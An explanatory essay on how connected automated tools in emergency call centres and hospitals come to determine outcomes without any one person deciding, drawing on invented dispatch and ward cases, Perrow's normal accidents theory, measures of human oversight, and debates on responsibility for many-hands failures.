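# How Connected Automated Systems Come to Make Decisions in Health and Emergency Services

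## What it means for connected tools to decide

Hospitals, ambulance services and emergency call centres use many automated tools, most of which do one limited job, such as locating a caller, turning speech into text or scoring how ill a patient is. Services buy these tools at different times, often from different suppliers, and then connect them so that the output of one feeds or triggers the next. The connected system can determine what happens to a patient or caller without any identifiable person having made that decision.

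In an invented example, a woman makes an emergency call from her father's flat on a weekday evening. Her father, who is 67, is having a heart attack. He is grey and sweating but insists that it is indigestion. At the call centre, a call handler talks to the daughter, and a dispatcher, who never hears the call, assigns ambulances. Five tools are also involved between the phone call and the hospital.

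| Tool | What the software computes | What a person sees | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location lookup | The phone's position | The call handler sees a pin on a map and an address already in the form | The address stands, and the later tools use it |
| Transcription | A running text of the caller's words | The call handler sees the text, with "indigestion" already entered as the main complaint | The text stands |
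| Urgency score | A priority from 1 (most urgent) to 4, from the text alone: here, 3 | The call handler sees the figure and a box for changing it | After 20 seconds the figure goes to the dispatcher |
| Vehicle proposal | Driving times of free ambulances, leaving out the nearest, which the rules reserve for priority 1 | The dispatcher sees one ambulance, 24 minutes away | After 15 seconds the order goes to the crew |
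| Hospital alert | The likely hospital and arrival time | The nurse in charge sees a new line on a screen: male, 67, indigestion, priority 3 | The software books an ordinary cubicle, and the heart team gets no call |

No tool malfunctions. The position is correct, the transcript is word for word, and priority 3 is a fair score for a description of a man with indigestion. The call handler hears him breathing hard in the background, but people in discomfort often do, and the score looks reasonable, so she leaves it unchanged. The dispatcher sees a priority 3 call and a suitable ambulance. The reserved ambulance is eight minutes away. The call handler and the dispatcher each accept a reasonable proposal, and the result is a 24-minute wait that no one person chose.

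The timers and the exact connections are invented, but the parts resemble real products. *Advanced Mobile Location*, a page by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), describes a protocol through which smartphones send their position to the emergency services without any action by the caller. EENA's *AML FAQ* (2020) puts the typical accuracy at 5 to 50 metres. Chenais (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine*, describes Corti, a system in which one model transcribes the call live and a second predicts cardiac arrest from the text. *How data can help emergency responders*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, describes call handlers noting more than words, including laboured breathing and sounds of danger in the background.

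Suppliers promise most about choosing which vehicle to send. Knogin states on its product page, *Dispatch Management*, that the recommendation is on screen "before the dispatcher finishes classifying the call". ZOLL sells computer-aided dispatch (software that records incidents, tracks vehicles and proposes which to send) and advertises that its product communicates assignments to units automatically. A dispatcher can't easily check a proposed vehicle by glancing at a map because, as the Michigan State 9-1-1 Committee points out, the closest one may not arrive first, for instance if its crew has to come in from home.

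Another invented example concerns a hospital patient, a woman of 80 recovering from a hip operation. Her nurse enters her pulse, temperature and breathing rate in the electronic record, and the laboratory's results are added automatically. Every 15 minutes, a program scores her risk of sudden deterioration on a scale of 100. If the score reaches 60, the paging system calls an emergency team. At two in the morning she scores 58, so no page goes out. The only doctor on duty goes to the patients whose scores did trigger a page, and by breakfast the woman is in intensive care.

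### Formal and effective authority

A person or office has formal authority when a law, contract or protocol gives them the right to decide. This authority is usually easy to find because it is written down. The *EMS Dispatch Policy* of Fresno County, California, defines dispatch protocols as something a dispatcher uses to determine the priority of a response, so the dispatcher formally decides the priority. Seattle's fire department, which uses Corti on live calls, similarly says in The Seattle Times' *Seattle uses AI to help triage divert 911 medical calls* (2026) that the dispatcher "still has the ultimate authority".

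Effective authority is actual control over the outcome, whoever holds the formal right to decide. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) call it real authority in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, and their model shows how someone without formal authority can have it even when nobody behaves badly. In the model, a superior may overrule her subordinate whenever she likes. With probability *E* she has learned enough about the options to choose for herself, and with probability *e* the subordinate has learned enough to propose something. If he has and she hasn't, she is right to approve his proposal, because his favourite option gives her on average a fraction α of the best possible result, while a blind choice of her own might be far worse than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore controls the outcome with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, despite having no formal authority.

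Suppose a dispatcher is in the superior's position and has time to look properly into one proposal in ten, while the software always has one ready. Then *E* is 0.1, *e* is 1, and the software's proposal settles nine cases in ten. The model doesn't fit perfectly, since Aghion and Tirole's subordinate is a person with his own interests and software has none. But the part about time and information still applies. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority downwards, and both are common in an emergency call centre.

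Saying that software "has" authority is shorthand. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), machine outputs can acquire authority through an organisation's rules, but the system does not hold that authority as a person in a role does. In the invented call, the relevant rules are the two timers and the reserved ambulance. The reserved ambulance matters most because the dispatcher never sees it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which is about research teams, observes that whoever controls which alternatives are presented can shape a decision without having final approval.

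A named decision-maker is an identifiable person who is assigned a decision, can change it and must answer for it. The dispatcher appears to fit this definition because she is assigned the choice of vehicle, can change it and has her login on the record. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* sets a stricter test for approval, which requires that the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and have a real ability to override. The dispatcher can't meet that test because she has only 15 seconds and no access to the call. Nobody was assigned to decide how long this man should wait for help.

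A handoff is a point where one tool, person or organisation passes a case or a result to the next. The recipient gets a version of the patient, and *Prioritising the Mobilisation of Emergency Medical Services*, a study of an ambulance control centre, argues that healthcare systems produce several such versions. In the father's case, the call handler has a description of a man breathing hard, while the dispatcher has the number 3.

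The default action is what the system does if no person intervenes. In the call centre, an ambulance leaves by default, while on the ward the default is that nobody comes, which is harder to notice. A default matters more if nobody reviews the case later. An ambulance leader told The Independent that when AI flags a concern on a scan, a health professional usually looks at it afterwards, whereas emergency calls don't have "the same level of safety net".

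### What belongs to the connection

This subject is easy to confuse with two others. One is the single machine built to act alone. Researchers grade such machines by autonomy. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) reviewed 93 systems and put 8 of them at a level where the system itself governs the action. None of the five tools in the invented call would rank high on a scale like that, so they might well escape attention. For 20 of the 67 systems in a technically conservative class, the same review either found no governance mechanism or had too little information to tell.

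The other related case is a single tool that advises a single person. Much of the research on clinical decision support (software that gives health staff alerts, scores or recommendations about a patient) covers this case, and it focuses mainly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Automation bias makes the problems of a connected system worse, but they can occur without it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, point out that a technically correct recommendation can still cause harm, for example if the threshold behind it sends more patients to a clinic than the clinic can see.

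*Multi-AI Complex Systems in Humanitarian Response* (Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz, 2022) presents a thought experiment about disaster relief. After a flood, an outside provider supplies satellite images, some of them already processed by AI. An analyst uses a second model to draw a flood map. A planning team feeds the map to a third model, which finds the worst-hit people and plots a route for a response team to drive. Suppose the route model makes an error, but the response team blames the map. The analyst then adjusts a map model that was working, which makes both the maps and the routes that depend on them worse, and the next complaint may go to the wrong team again. Every model in the chain may have passed its own assessment. The paper offers no measurements, but its example adds to the invented call by showing that connections carry corrections as well as results and can misdirect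 both.

Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz call such arrangements multi-AI systems. Political theorists use the term "problem of many hands" when so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. In public administration, a "system-level bureaucracy" is an office in which software decides individual cases and the officials who matter are those who design that software. Aspen Medical, a healthcare company, describes a "stack" of tools that nobody routinely validates as a whole.

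"Emergent decision authority" means effective authority that a connected system gains through its connections, without anyone granting it. The phrase is a description, not an established technical term. The closest wording in the literature is probably in *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, a review of 21 publications, which describes clinical agency as "emergent from interactions" among components and people.

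There is a good reason to doubt that the tools themselves decide. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) suggests that for automated operations "authority may have been exercised earlier", when an executive approved the objectives, thresholds and permissions. On the ward this seems largely right. Somebody chose the threshold of 60, perhaps because the team could not keep up with the pages that 55 would bring, and one can ask them why. The emergency call is a harder case. One manager approved the scoring tool, another approved the rule that holds an ambulance back, and the hospital approved its own alert. Each had reasons, but nobody approved the combination, which left a man with a heart attack waiting 24 minutes for a crew, with no heart team ready at the hospital.

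### Why services connect their tools

Services connect these tools mostly because they are short of staff, not to take decisions away from staff. In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, Ramos, a police chief writing for the trade press, says the basic model of call handling has hardly changed since the 1980s: a person answers, types, sets the priority and dispatches. Police1's *How AI call automation can ease the strain on 911 centers* cites estimates that 15 to over 30 per cent of dispatchers leave each year, and that in some places more than 60 per cent of calls are not emergencies.

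Speed is the other main attraction. *Locating you in an emergency*, from the EU's space agency (EUSPA), reports tests in which most location messages reached the call centre within 30 seconds of the start of the call. Chenais cites a study in which Corti's model recognised cardiac arrests faster than dispatchers did, though the model worked from past calls. Crisis Response Journal reports a study of a Dutch ambulance region in which AI dispatch decisions raised on-time responses to highly urgent requests by 0.77 per cent, equivalent to more than seven extra ambulance shifts a week.

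Connecting tools also spares people from entering the same facts again. Chenais notes that health professionals spend up to half their time on documentation, and describes a statistical method that matched Boston's ambulance reports to hospital records with 99.4 per cent sensitivity and no manual review. A tool that cannot exchange data with the others saves less of this work. EENA's *Artificial intelligence handbook* (2026) advises services to look for tools that fit into existing platforms, and warns that isolated technologies may be counterproductive.

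The same text says that "decisions must remain in human hands". It also expresses the hope that new tools will start in minor roles, grow in importance and become official, as computer-aided dispatch once did. These aims are compatible only if somebody keeps checking, because if a tool grows in importance by small steps, people may never ask who decides. Going back also gets harder as other work comes to depend on the tool. Participants in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* described hospitals redesigning whole care pathways around one AI function, such as scan results within seconds, so that a failure there would spread quickly through the rest of the pathway.

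The size of the benefits is less certain than the marketing suggests. Chenais found that most research on AI in emergency medicine was retrospective, and that few suppliers had tested their products against key health measures. In a validation study, KATE, a triage tool used at 16 US hospitals to sort patients by urgency, was 27 per cent more accurate than the average nurse, but nobody had yet published a study of its effect on patients.

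### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show that an outcome is possible and which steps lead to it. Aghion and Tirole's model does this for rubber-stamping, but it cannot show how often real dispatchers rubber-stamp decisions. Simulations and controlled trials can establish cause, since the experimenter changes one link and compares the results. But they lack realism, since the clinicians in them often judge written cases with no patients waiting.

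Observing working systems captures the effects of the queue, but makes it harder to establish what caused a harm and how often such harms occur. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a set of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, of which 16 per cent described actual harm. That percentage is not the risk of harm from using a device, because nobody counted how often people used the devices without incident. The findings also depend on which stage of the process a study measures. In 16 Kenyan clinics, reviewers found actively harmful advice from a language model in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days. Someone who read only the earlier study would expect injured patients, while the trial alone would not reveal that bad advice had been getting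 into the record.

Official inquiries can follow a single failure through every handoff, often with documents and testimony that no researcher could obtain. But they start from cases that went badly, so they provide little evidence of how often the same arrangement works. Laws and regulations establish who holds formal authority and what duties come with it, but only the other kinds of evidence can show whether that person controls the outcome in practice.

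## How a decision passes from people to connected tools

Whether effective authority moves from people to a tool depends on how a service connects the tool to the people and other tools around it. An opinion article on EMS1, a trade site for ambulance services, goes too far in claiming that "each automation shifts decision authority", since a program that corrects the spelling in a patient's notes shifts very little. A few ordinary features of how tools are connected cause most of the shift, which can happen even when the model works properly and employees are careful.

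### Filters and thresholds

A filter determines which cases a person sees. Suppose a hospital monitors 1,000 people with heart failure in their homes. Each morning a program ranks them by weight, pulse and blood pressure, and puts the top 50 on a nurse's list. The nurse can overrule the program on any of those 50, but she can't help the other 950 because she has no reason to think that any particular one of them needs a call. If 12 patients are getting worse and only nine are on the list, the program has already determined that the other three won't get a call that morning. The nurse's log won't show that they were missed, because it only records her decisions about the 50 patients on the list.

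The patients are still much better off with the list, because a nurse who picked 50 names at random would, on average, reach fewer than one of the 12. The only problem is that the list seems to help her decide, when it has already made 950 of the decisions.

Filtering may also gradually weaken people's ability to spot subtle patterns. HSToday's *When Models Reshape Systems*, an essay that uses hypothetical cases and no data, suggests this happens to technicians once a model becomes the first filter for their sensor readings. It seems plausible for the nurse too, since someone who sees only the top 50 gets little practice at recognising subtle deterioration.

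A threshold turns a score, which can be a little higher or lower, into a yes or a no, and in a connected system the yes starts another tool. On the invented ward, nobody came when the score was 58, but a team would have come at 60. Suppose the page to the team also marks the patient as a likely case for intensive care, and the bed software then holds the last free bed for her. One extra heartbeat a minute could then determine whether she gets both a team and a bed or neither.

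A second problem arises when a hospital uses a threshold that was chosen for another purpose. For example, the supplier of an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may set the threshold low to miss almost nobody, because it expects a nurse to check each alert. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the alert flags 29 of them along with 120 others. This is reasonable for a nurse, who has to make only 149 quick checks. But if the hospital keeps the same threshold and connects the alert to the software that orders antibiotics, the 120 people without sepsis will get antibiotics unless somebody cancels the order.

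*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls the general form of this problem "loss mismatch". The measure engineers use to judge an early model may not penalise the errors that are most harmful to a later model.

### Timers and volume

Whenever checking a proposal takes longer than the timer allows, the default action takes effect. The dispatcher in the father's case has 15 seconds. If she needs 40 to open the call notes and look for a closer ambulance, the crew gets its order before she has finished, whether or not she would have agreed. If two proposals arrive together, the time for one may run out while she is reading the other.

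The service could instead hold every ambulance until the dispatcher confirms. That would give her a real veto, but a patient in cardiac arrest would wait whenever she was busy with another call. Sending by default is often better because it avoids a delay that can't be undone, and the dispatcher can still recall the ambulance. With either default, whoever chooses it and sets the length of the timer decides many cases in advance.

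A large number of recommendations can have the same effect as a timer. Suppose a clinician receives 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift. Even with no breaks and no other work, she has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, she can check 80 and has to take the other 320 on trust. In Aghion and Tirole's model, her probability of knowing enough to choose for herself is then at most 0.2. There may be no single supplier to blame, because eight tools that each produce a manageable 50 recommendations per shift add up to 400.

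Lack of time makes errors harder to notice as well as harder to stop. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists insufficient presentation time, badly designed screens and gaps in training among the things that prevent a supervisor from detecting a problem. Fatigue is a related problem, and the clinician's shift lasts eight hours. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU lets airport screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time to prevent their performance from declining, although little is known about how it changes over time.

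### Two alerts from one reading

When several tools use the same data, a program that combines their results can count the same evidence twice. Suppose that 10 per cent of a group of patients are seriously ill, so the odds that a given patient is ill are 1 to 9. Each of two tools can raise an alert that is five times as likely in an ill patient as in a well one, so either alert alone multiplies the odds by 5.

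If the alerts are independent, the combined odds are 1/9 × 5 × 5 = 25/9, which is a probability of 25 in 34, or about 74 per cent. But if both alerts rest on the same reading, the second adds no information, so the odds are 1/9 × 5 = 5/9 and the probability is 5 in 14, or about 36 per cent.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and each alert goes off for half of the ill patients and a tenth of the well ones. One alert picks out 50 ill people and 90 well people. A second, independent alert would go off for half of those 50 and a tenth of those 90, leaving 25 ill people and 9 well people flagged by both. But if both tools take the pulse from the same clip on the patient's finger, the second alert goes off for the same 140 people, only 50 of whom are ill.

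If the program calls an emergency team whenever the estimated risk passes 50 per cent, the mistaken figure of 74 per cent triggers a call that the correct figure of 36 per cent would not. Both suppliers described their alerts accurately, and the error comes entirely from the way somebody combined them. A doctor looking at the screen might well make the same mistake, because alerts from two companies seem to confirm each other.

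The error can also lead to patients being sent home. Suppose a patient has an initial risk of 10 per cent, and two reassuring results each divide the odds by 5. The risk falls to about 2.2 per cent if both results rest on one reading, and to about 0.4 per cent if they are independent. A program that discharges anyone below 1 per cent would discharge this patient only if it wrongly treated the results as independent.

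Separate sensors and suppliers help, but they don't guarantee that failures will be independent. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment on 27 independently written versions of a program. The experimenters ran each version through a million tests, and the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. A patient with unusual symptoms could be one of those harder inputs.

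The paper also gives an example with invented figures, in which a clinician is wrong in 9.5 per cent of cases and a language model in 7.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 per cent of cases. In the example, both are wrong in 1.5 per cent, about twice as often, so the model is a weaker safety check than its accuracy suggests. A checker who has already seen the first answer is likely to be weaker still.

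### Why the override rate doesn't show who decides

One way to check whether staff still control the outcome is to measure the override rate, the share of a tool's proposals that reviewers change or reject. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong. If two reviewers each check all 1,000 and change 40, both have an override rate of 4%.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals changed | 40 | 40 |
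| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong proposals caught | 38 | 4 |
| Correct proposals changed | 2 | 36 |
| Wrong proposals let through | 12 | 46 |
| Share of errors caught | 76% | 8% |

Someone who changed 40 proposals at random would catch two of the wrong ones on average, so Reviewer B does only slightly better than chance. If every change to a correct proposal makes it wrong, Reviewer B leaves 82 wrong results and Reviewer A leaves 14, compared with 50 for the software alone. Both reviewers have the same override rate, so a manager who looked only at that rate could not tell them apart.

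The override rate also depends on how good the tool is. A reviewer who changes nothing all week may have stopped reading, or the tool may have made no mistakes. The rate excludes every case that a filter removed earlier, because reviewers never saw a proposal to override.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a problem of signal detection. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, distinguishes a person's ability to tell a real signal from noise from their readiness to report one. In oversight, these are the ability to tell wrong proposals from right ones and the willingness to object, and the override rate depends on both.

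The useful figure is the share of errors a reviewer catches, but calculating it requires knowing how many proposals were wrong, which nobody knows in ordinary work. A service can instead mix, say, 50 proposals it knows to be wrong into the normal stream, without telling the reviewers which they are, and count how many each reviewer stops. Reviewer A would stop about 38 and Reviewer B about four. With 50 planted errors, chance could move A's result by roughly 12 percentage points either way, so the test is precise enough to separate A from B but not to rank two reviewers of similar ability.

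Airports already do something like this. Under a method called threat image projection, software adds fictional weapons or other banned items to X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener finds them.

The test should count the errors that people stop, not the ones they notice. If a dispatcher spots a planted error after the crew has its order, the patient would have been no better off. Counting stopped errors captures the effects of the timer, the workload and the screen as well as the dispatcher's alertness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an account in which effective oversight requires four things: causal power (the ability to change the result), epistemic access (enough information to judge it), self-control and fitting intentions. A low count shows that at least one of these is missing, but it doesn't identify which.

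It also matters where the service inserts errors, because a wrong proposal on the reviewer's screen tests only the reviewer. To test the connected system, the service has to insert the error at the start, for instance by adding a fictitious heart patient whose readings show that he is getting worse. If the program leaves him off the nurse's list, even a careful nurse would not catch the mistake.

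Planting errors to test reviewers has practical difficulties. If reviewers miss a planted error, somebody must be able to withdraw it before it reaches a real crew or patient. Errors that look artificial will be too easy to find. Planting them also makes errors more common, and people are better at finding things that turn up often, so the results may overstate how well reviewers normally do. Even so, counting the planted errors that reviewers catch would be more informative than knowing only that a reviewer is present. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) refers to cases in which operators did find errors by automated systems, while the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human doesn't in itself ensure better outcomes.

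### A correction sent to the wrong model

People who catch an error still have to send the correction to the right place. In the flood-response example by Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz, an analyst makes a flood map from an outside company's satellite images, a planning team uses the map in its route model, and a response team drives the resulting route. The response team also receives the map. When the team arrives, people in the flooded area may tell it that it has come to the wrong place or that there is a better road.

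The response team can then take the complaint back to the planners or, because it also has the map, straight to the image analyst. The planners can pass complaints to the analyst too, and may not know whether the response team has already done so. The analyst might then double count again, treating one complaint as two. Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz think the analyst is unlikely to report anything to the image company, so the company may never learn of an error that began there.

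Suppose the route model is at fault because it ignores weak bridges. The response team's truck has to turn back, and the team reports that the road was impassable and the map must be wrong. (The bridge is an added detail, but the mistaken report is in the original example.) The analyst marks the road as flooded and updates the map model. The map was correct, so the map model has now learned to treat some dry ground as flooded, and the next map is worse. The route model still ignores weak bridges, and its routes also get worse because they rely on that map.

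Next time the map really is wrong, but the response team complains to the planners, who adjust the route model to correct an error it doesn't have. After two rounds, both models have learned from false corrections, even though everyone reported problems promptly and acted on the reports they received.

The flood is a thought experiment, but technical research has examined why corrections in a chain of models can go wrong. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a system that wrote captions for photographs. One model listed what was in the picture, a second wrote possible captions from the list, and a third chose the best. The designers had expected improvements to the first model to help most, but improvements to the third helped more.

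Even an accurate correction sometimes made the caption worse. The list for one picture wrongly included a computer. When people corrected the list, the second model rated a teddy bear wearing glasses as unlikely and described a person instead. Wu and colleagues call an upgrade a "self-defeating improvement" if it improves one model at its own task but makes a later model worse, even after engineers retrain the later one. For example, a model that separates cats from dogs might improve by treating all dogs alike, but it would then be useless as the first stage of a program that tells breeds apart.

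Such systems can be repaired, but somebody has to know how their models connect. In the captioning experiment, correcting all three models together raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8 to 86.9 per cent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that harm usually appears in a different layer from the one where the control belongs. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) describes hospital executives who struggle to find out which AI systems they have and where these operate. It attributes this to isolated tools and recommends putting them on a shared platform. That could make the connections easier to trace, but it would probably also create more of them.

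### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such failures after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His encyclopedia entry on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect, so every part will sometimes fail. Whether small failures combine into a large one depends on two properties of the system.

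Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or expected. Typical signs are feedback loops, components that serve several functions at once, and operators who have only indirect information about what is happening. Tight coupling means there is little room to recover, because the process can't wait, the steps have a fixed order, and there are few spare people or machines. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or retract a mistaken decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand a failure even when they can't stop it. Perrow is concerned with systems that have both properties.

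At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any of them separately, but together the failures produced correct but misleading instrument readings. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted. The rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours later hadn't seen what was wrong.

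Perrow lists hospitals among complex and tightly coupled systems. According to a note from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, many healthcare organisations are complex by the definitions in his *Normal Accidents* (1999), but only hospitals are tightly coupled. The note's test for tight coupling is whether a process, once begun, must finish within a certain time. An emergency call seems to meet that test too. Connecting tools can add complexity, as with the finger clip that feeds two alerts, and tighten coupling, as with the dispatcher's 15-second timer.

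The theory also explains why it is hard to decide who should be in charge. Fast, tightly coupled processes need central decisions, but often only the people closest to the work can make sense of an unexpected interaction. In the father's case, managers set the timers and the rule about the reserved ambulance centrally, but only the call handler had the one useful clue, his laboured breathing.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two properties but consider his conclusion too pessimistic. They argue that redundancy (extra safety devices and backups) is the only engineering remedy he considers. They agree that redundancy can backfire, as it did in 1966 when a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the coolant. But designers can also loosen the coupling. Air traffic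 control, for example, divides the sky into sectors, strictly limits how aircraft pass between them, and keeps planes far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time.

Dulac and colleagues also point out that accidents can happen even when every component works. This explanation fits the father's case better than Perrow's, since none of the five tools failed.

Perrow later became somewhat less pessimistic. When the year 2000 arrived, many computers failed to handle the date, but the failures stayed isolated. He concluded that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought", though he credited earlier repairs too. He regards accidents from interacting failures as rare, and ordinary failures of single components as far more common. His theory helps identify which connected systems are vulnerable, but it doesn't predict how often they will harm anyone.

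### Organisations did this before software

All of these mechanisms are older than computers. A receptionist filters calls, a rule written on paper can hold an ambulance in reserve, and a consultant with 60 letters to sign at the end of the day will not read them all. Two doctors who rely on the same mistaken note may appear to confirm each other. Perrow describes how two US fighters shot down two friendly helicopters in clear weather, after flying past to inspect them. An analysis attributed the shootdown to many small mistakes combined with poor coordination between organisations.

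If the father's call had gone to an office that uses paper, the man would quite possibly still have waited 24 minutes. The call handler would have written "indigestion, priority 3" on a slip and passed it to the dispatcher, who would have had a written rule about the reserved ambulance. This is a serious objection to blaming automation for the outcome, so any case against the connected system has to rest on specific ways it differs from the paper one.

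Speed is one difference, but only when a default action takes effect before a person could finish checking. The dispatcher with the paper slip can take 40 seconds if she needs them. But if handling paper adds a minute to every call, patients whose priority was correct also wait longer.

Scale matters because it can concentrate errors. If 100 call handlers each misjudge 5 per cent of calls, their mistakes will be fairly scattered. A single scoring model with the same error rate makes as many mistakes, but they may fall on the same kind of caller every time, such as men who say they have indigestion. If a caller rings again, another call handler might judge differently, whereas a fixed model will give the same words the same score. A national protocol on paper would have much the same weakness, so this is partly a problem with standard rules in general. However, one correction to a standard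 rule can fix a fault everywhere, and software makes this easier.

The most important difference is probably that connected tools leave no one to question. In the paper office, the dispatcher can call across the room to ask what the man sounded like, and the call handler can mention his breathing even though the form has no space for it. Connected tools pass on only what their designers provided for. HSToday points out that supervisors may see that a model has raised a priority score but be unable to reconstruct why. The supplier's engineers might be able to explain the score, but they know nothing about the caller.

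Human organisations can lose this kind of exchange too, such as when the dispatcher works in another building or a junior nurse is afraid to question a consultant. A connected system can sometimes keep it with a simple feature. In the father's case, a button that put the dispatcher through to the call handler might have been enough, provided the timer stopped while they talked.

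## Who answers for a decision that no one person made

Suppose the father survives with a damaged heart, and his daughter asks the ambulance service who decided he should wait 24 minutes. The service can tell her who took the call, who sat at the dispatch screen and which companies sold the software, but it can't tell her who made the decision. Philosophers and political scientists have argued about such cases for decades, mostly in relation to governments and large companies.

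### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands while writing about government officials. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) wrote that people usually blamed either whoever was at the top or the organisation as a whole. He thought both distorted the idea of responsibility and preferred to keep asking what each person had done.

Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that a person is responsible for an outcome if her act or omission helped to cause it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In the father's case, many people meet the first condition. The ambulance eight minutes away would have gone if the call handler had changed the 3 to a 1, or if a manager had never reserved it for priority 1 calls. But most of them can plead ignorance. The dispatcher hadn't heard the call and couldn't see the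 nearer ambulance, and the manager who reserved it may have known nothing about how the scoring tool worked.

Thompson thinks we too easily accept excuses such as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuse works for one person, it works for everyone else who would have done the same, and nobody is responsible. He therefore sets aside anything else that would have been enough to produce the outcome, and counts an act as a cause if the outcome would then have required it. Connected tools allow a new version of the excuse, because a dispatcher who approves a bad order after ten seconds can point out that the timer would have sent it five seconds later. The question of responsibility then passes to whoever set the timer to 15 seconds.

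He also holds an executive responsible for a mistake she did not foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. People having a heart attack sometimes call it indigestion, so a manager should expect a case like this one if she lets a score based only on text determine which ambulances the dispatcher can see.

Responsibility can be easier to assign when the outcome is described narrowly. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, it might have been impossible to find one person who caused the environmental damage, but easier to find people who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, perhaps nobody is responsible for the 24-minute wait, while a particular manager is responsible for never testing the five tools together on a caller who gets the symptoms wrong.

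Thompson (2014) concedes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that even after we have blamed everyone as far as we fairly can, the harm may exceed the sum of what the individuals did. A few small lapses don't seem to add up to a ruined heart. He rejects holding only the organisation responsible, because that would either blame all its members equally or excuse them all. Instead, he proposes appointing people to oversee the organisation's design, so that we know who should answer for the next failure.

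The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computers in the 1990s. She also described three other barriers to accountability, recounted by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022): developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies own software without being liable for it. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac 25* applies her list to a radiation therapy machine that harmed patients in the 1980s. A court or an employer can refuse to accept "it was a bug" or "the computer did it", and a legislature can change who is liable. The problem of many hands is harder to deal with because it can remain even when everyone is honest and nothing has malfunctioned.

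*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) extends the argument to separate companies that pass data to one another, each with a limited view of the rest of the chain. The father's case is closer to this than to a single government department. An investigator can interview everyone in one department, but the company that transcribed the call may have no contract with the hospital and may not know that the hospital uses its text.

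### Machines that nobody can predict

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias made a more radical argument. We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does, which is fair because they can predict and control it. But a machine that learns can change its own rules while people are using it. If neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do, even in principle, neither has enough control to be responsible. Society can either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

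This problem is different from the problem of many hands. The father's case involves many contributors, but it could arise without a machine that learns. All five tools could follow fixed rules, and an engineer could predict exactly what each would do with his call.

The argument is weak where it infers that nobody is responsible for a harm because nobody could predict it. A doctor can't predict which patient will react badly to a drug, but she is still responsible for prescribing it, choosing the dose and watching the patient afterwards. Thompson's standard for executives is similar, since it concerns kinds of mistake rather than particular ones. Matthias's argument is stronger when a learning machine causes a kind of harm that nobody had any reason to expect. In that case there may be no one to blame, although someone might still owe the patient compensation.

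### Where the discretion went

If the people at the screens no longer decide, perhaps the software's designers do. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described how some large public agencies became system-level bureaucracies, in which system analysts and software designers replaced officials who had used their own judgement with individual clients. If this is right, discretion has moved to the designers, and the daughter should put her question to them.

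Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, makes a similar argument about newer systems. He calls relying on a human reviewer at the end of the process an "oversight fallacy", because people set the objectives and trade-offs long before the reviewer sees any output. He also separates administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as failing to decide openly who gets priority.

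The father's case may contain both. Engineers should be able to defend a score that uses only the text of a call. But reserving an ambulance for priority 1 makes some people wait longer so that the most urgent patients don't have to. That may be a good policy, but it is a choice about whose wait matters most, and a health authority should defend it in public.

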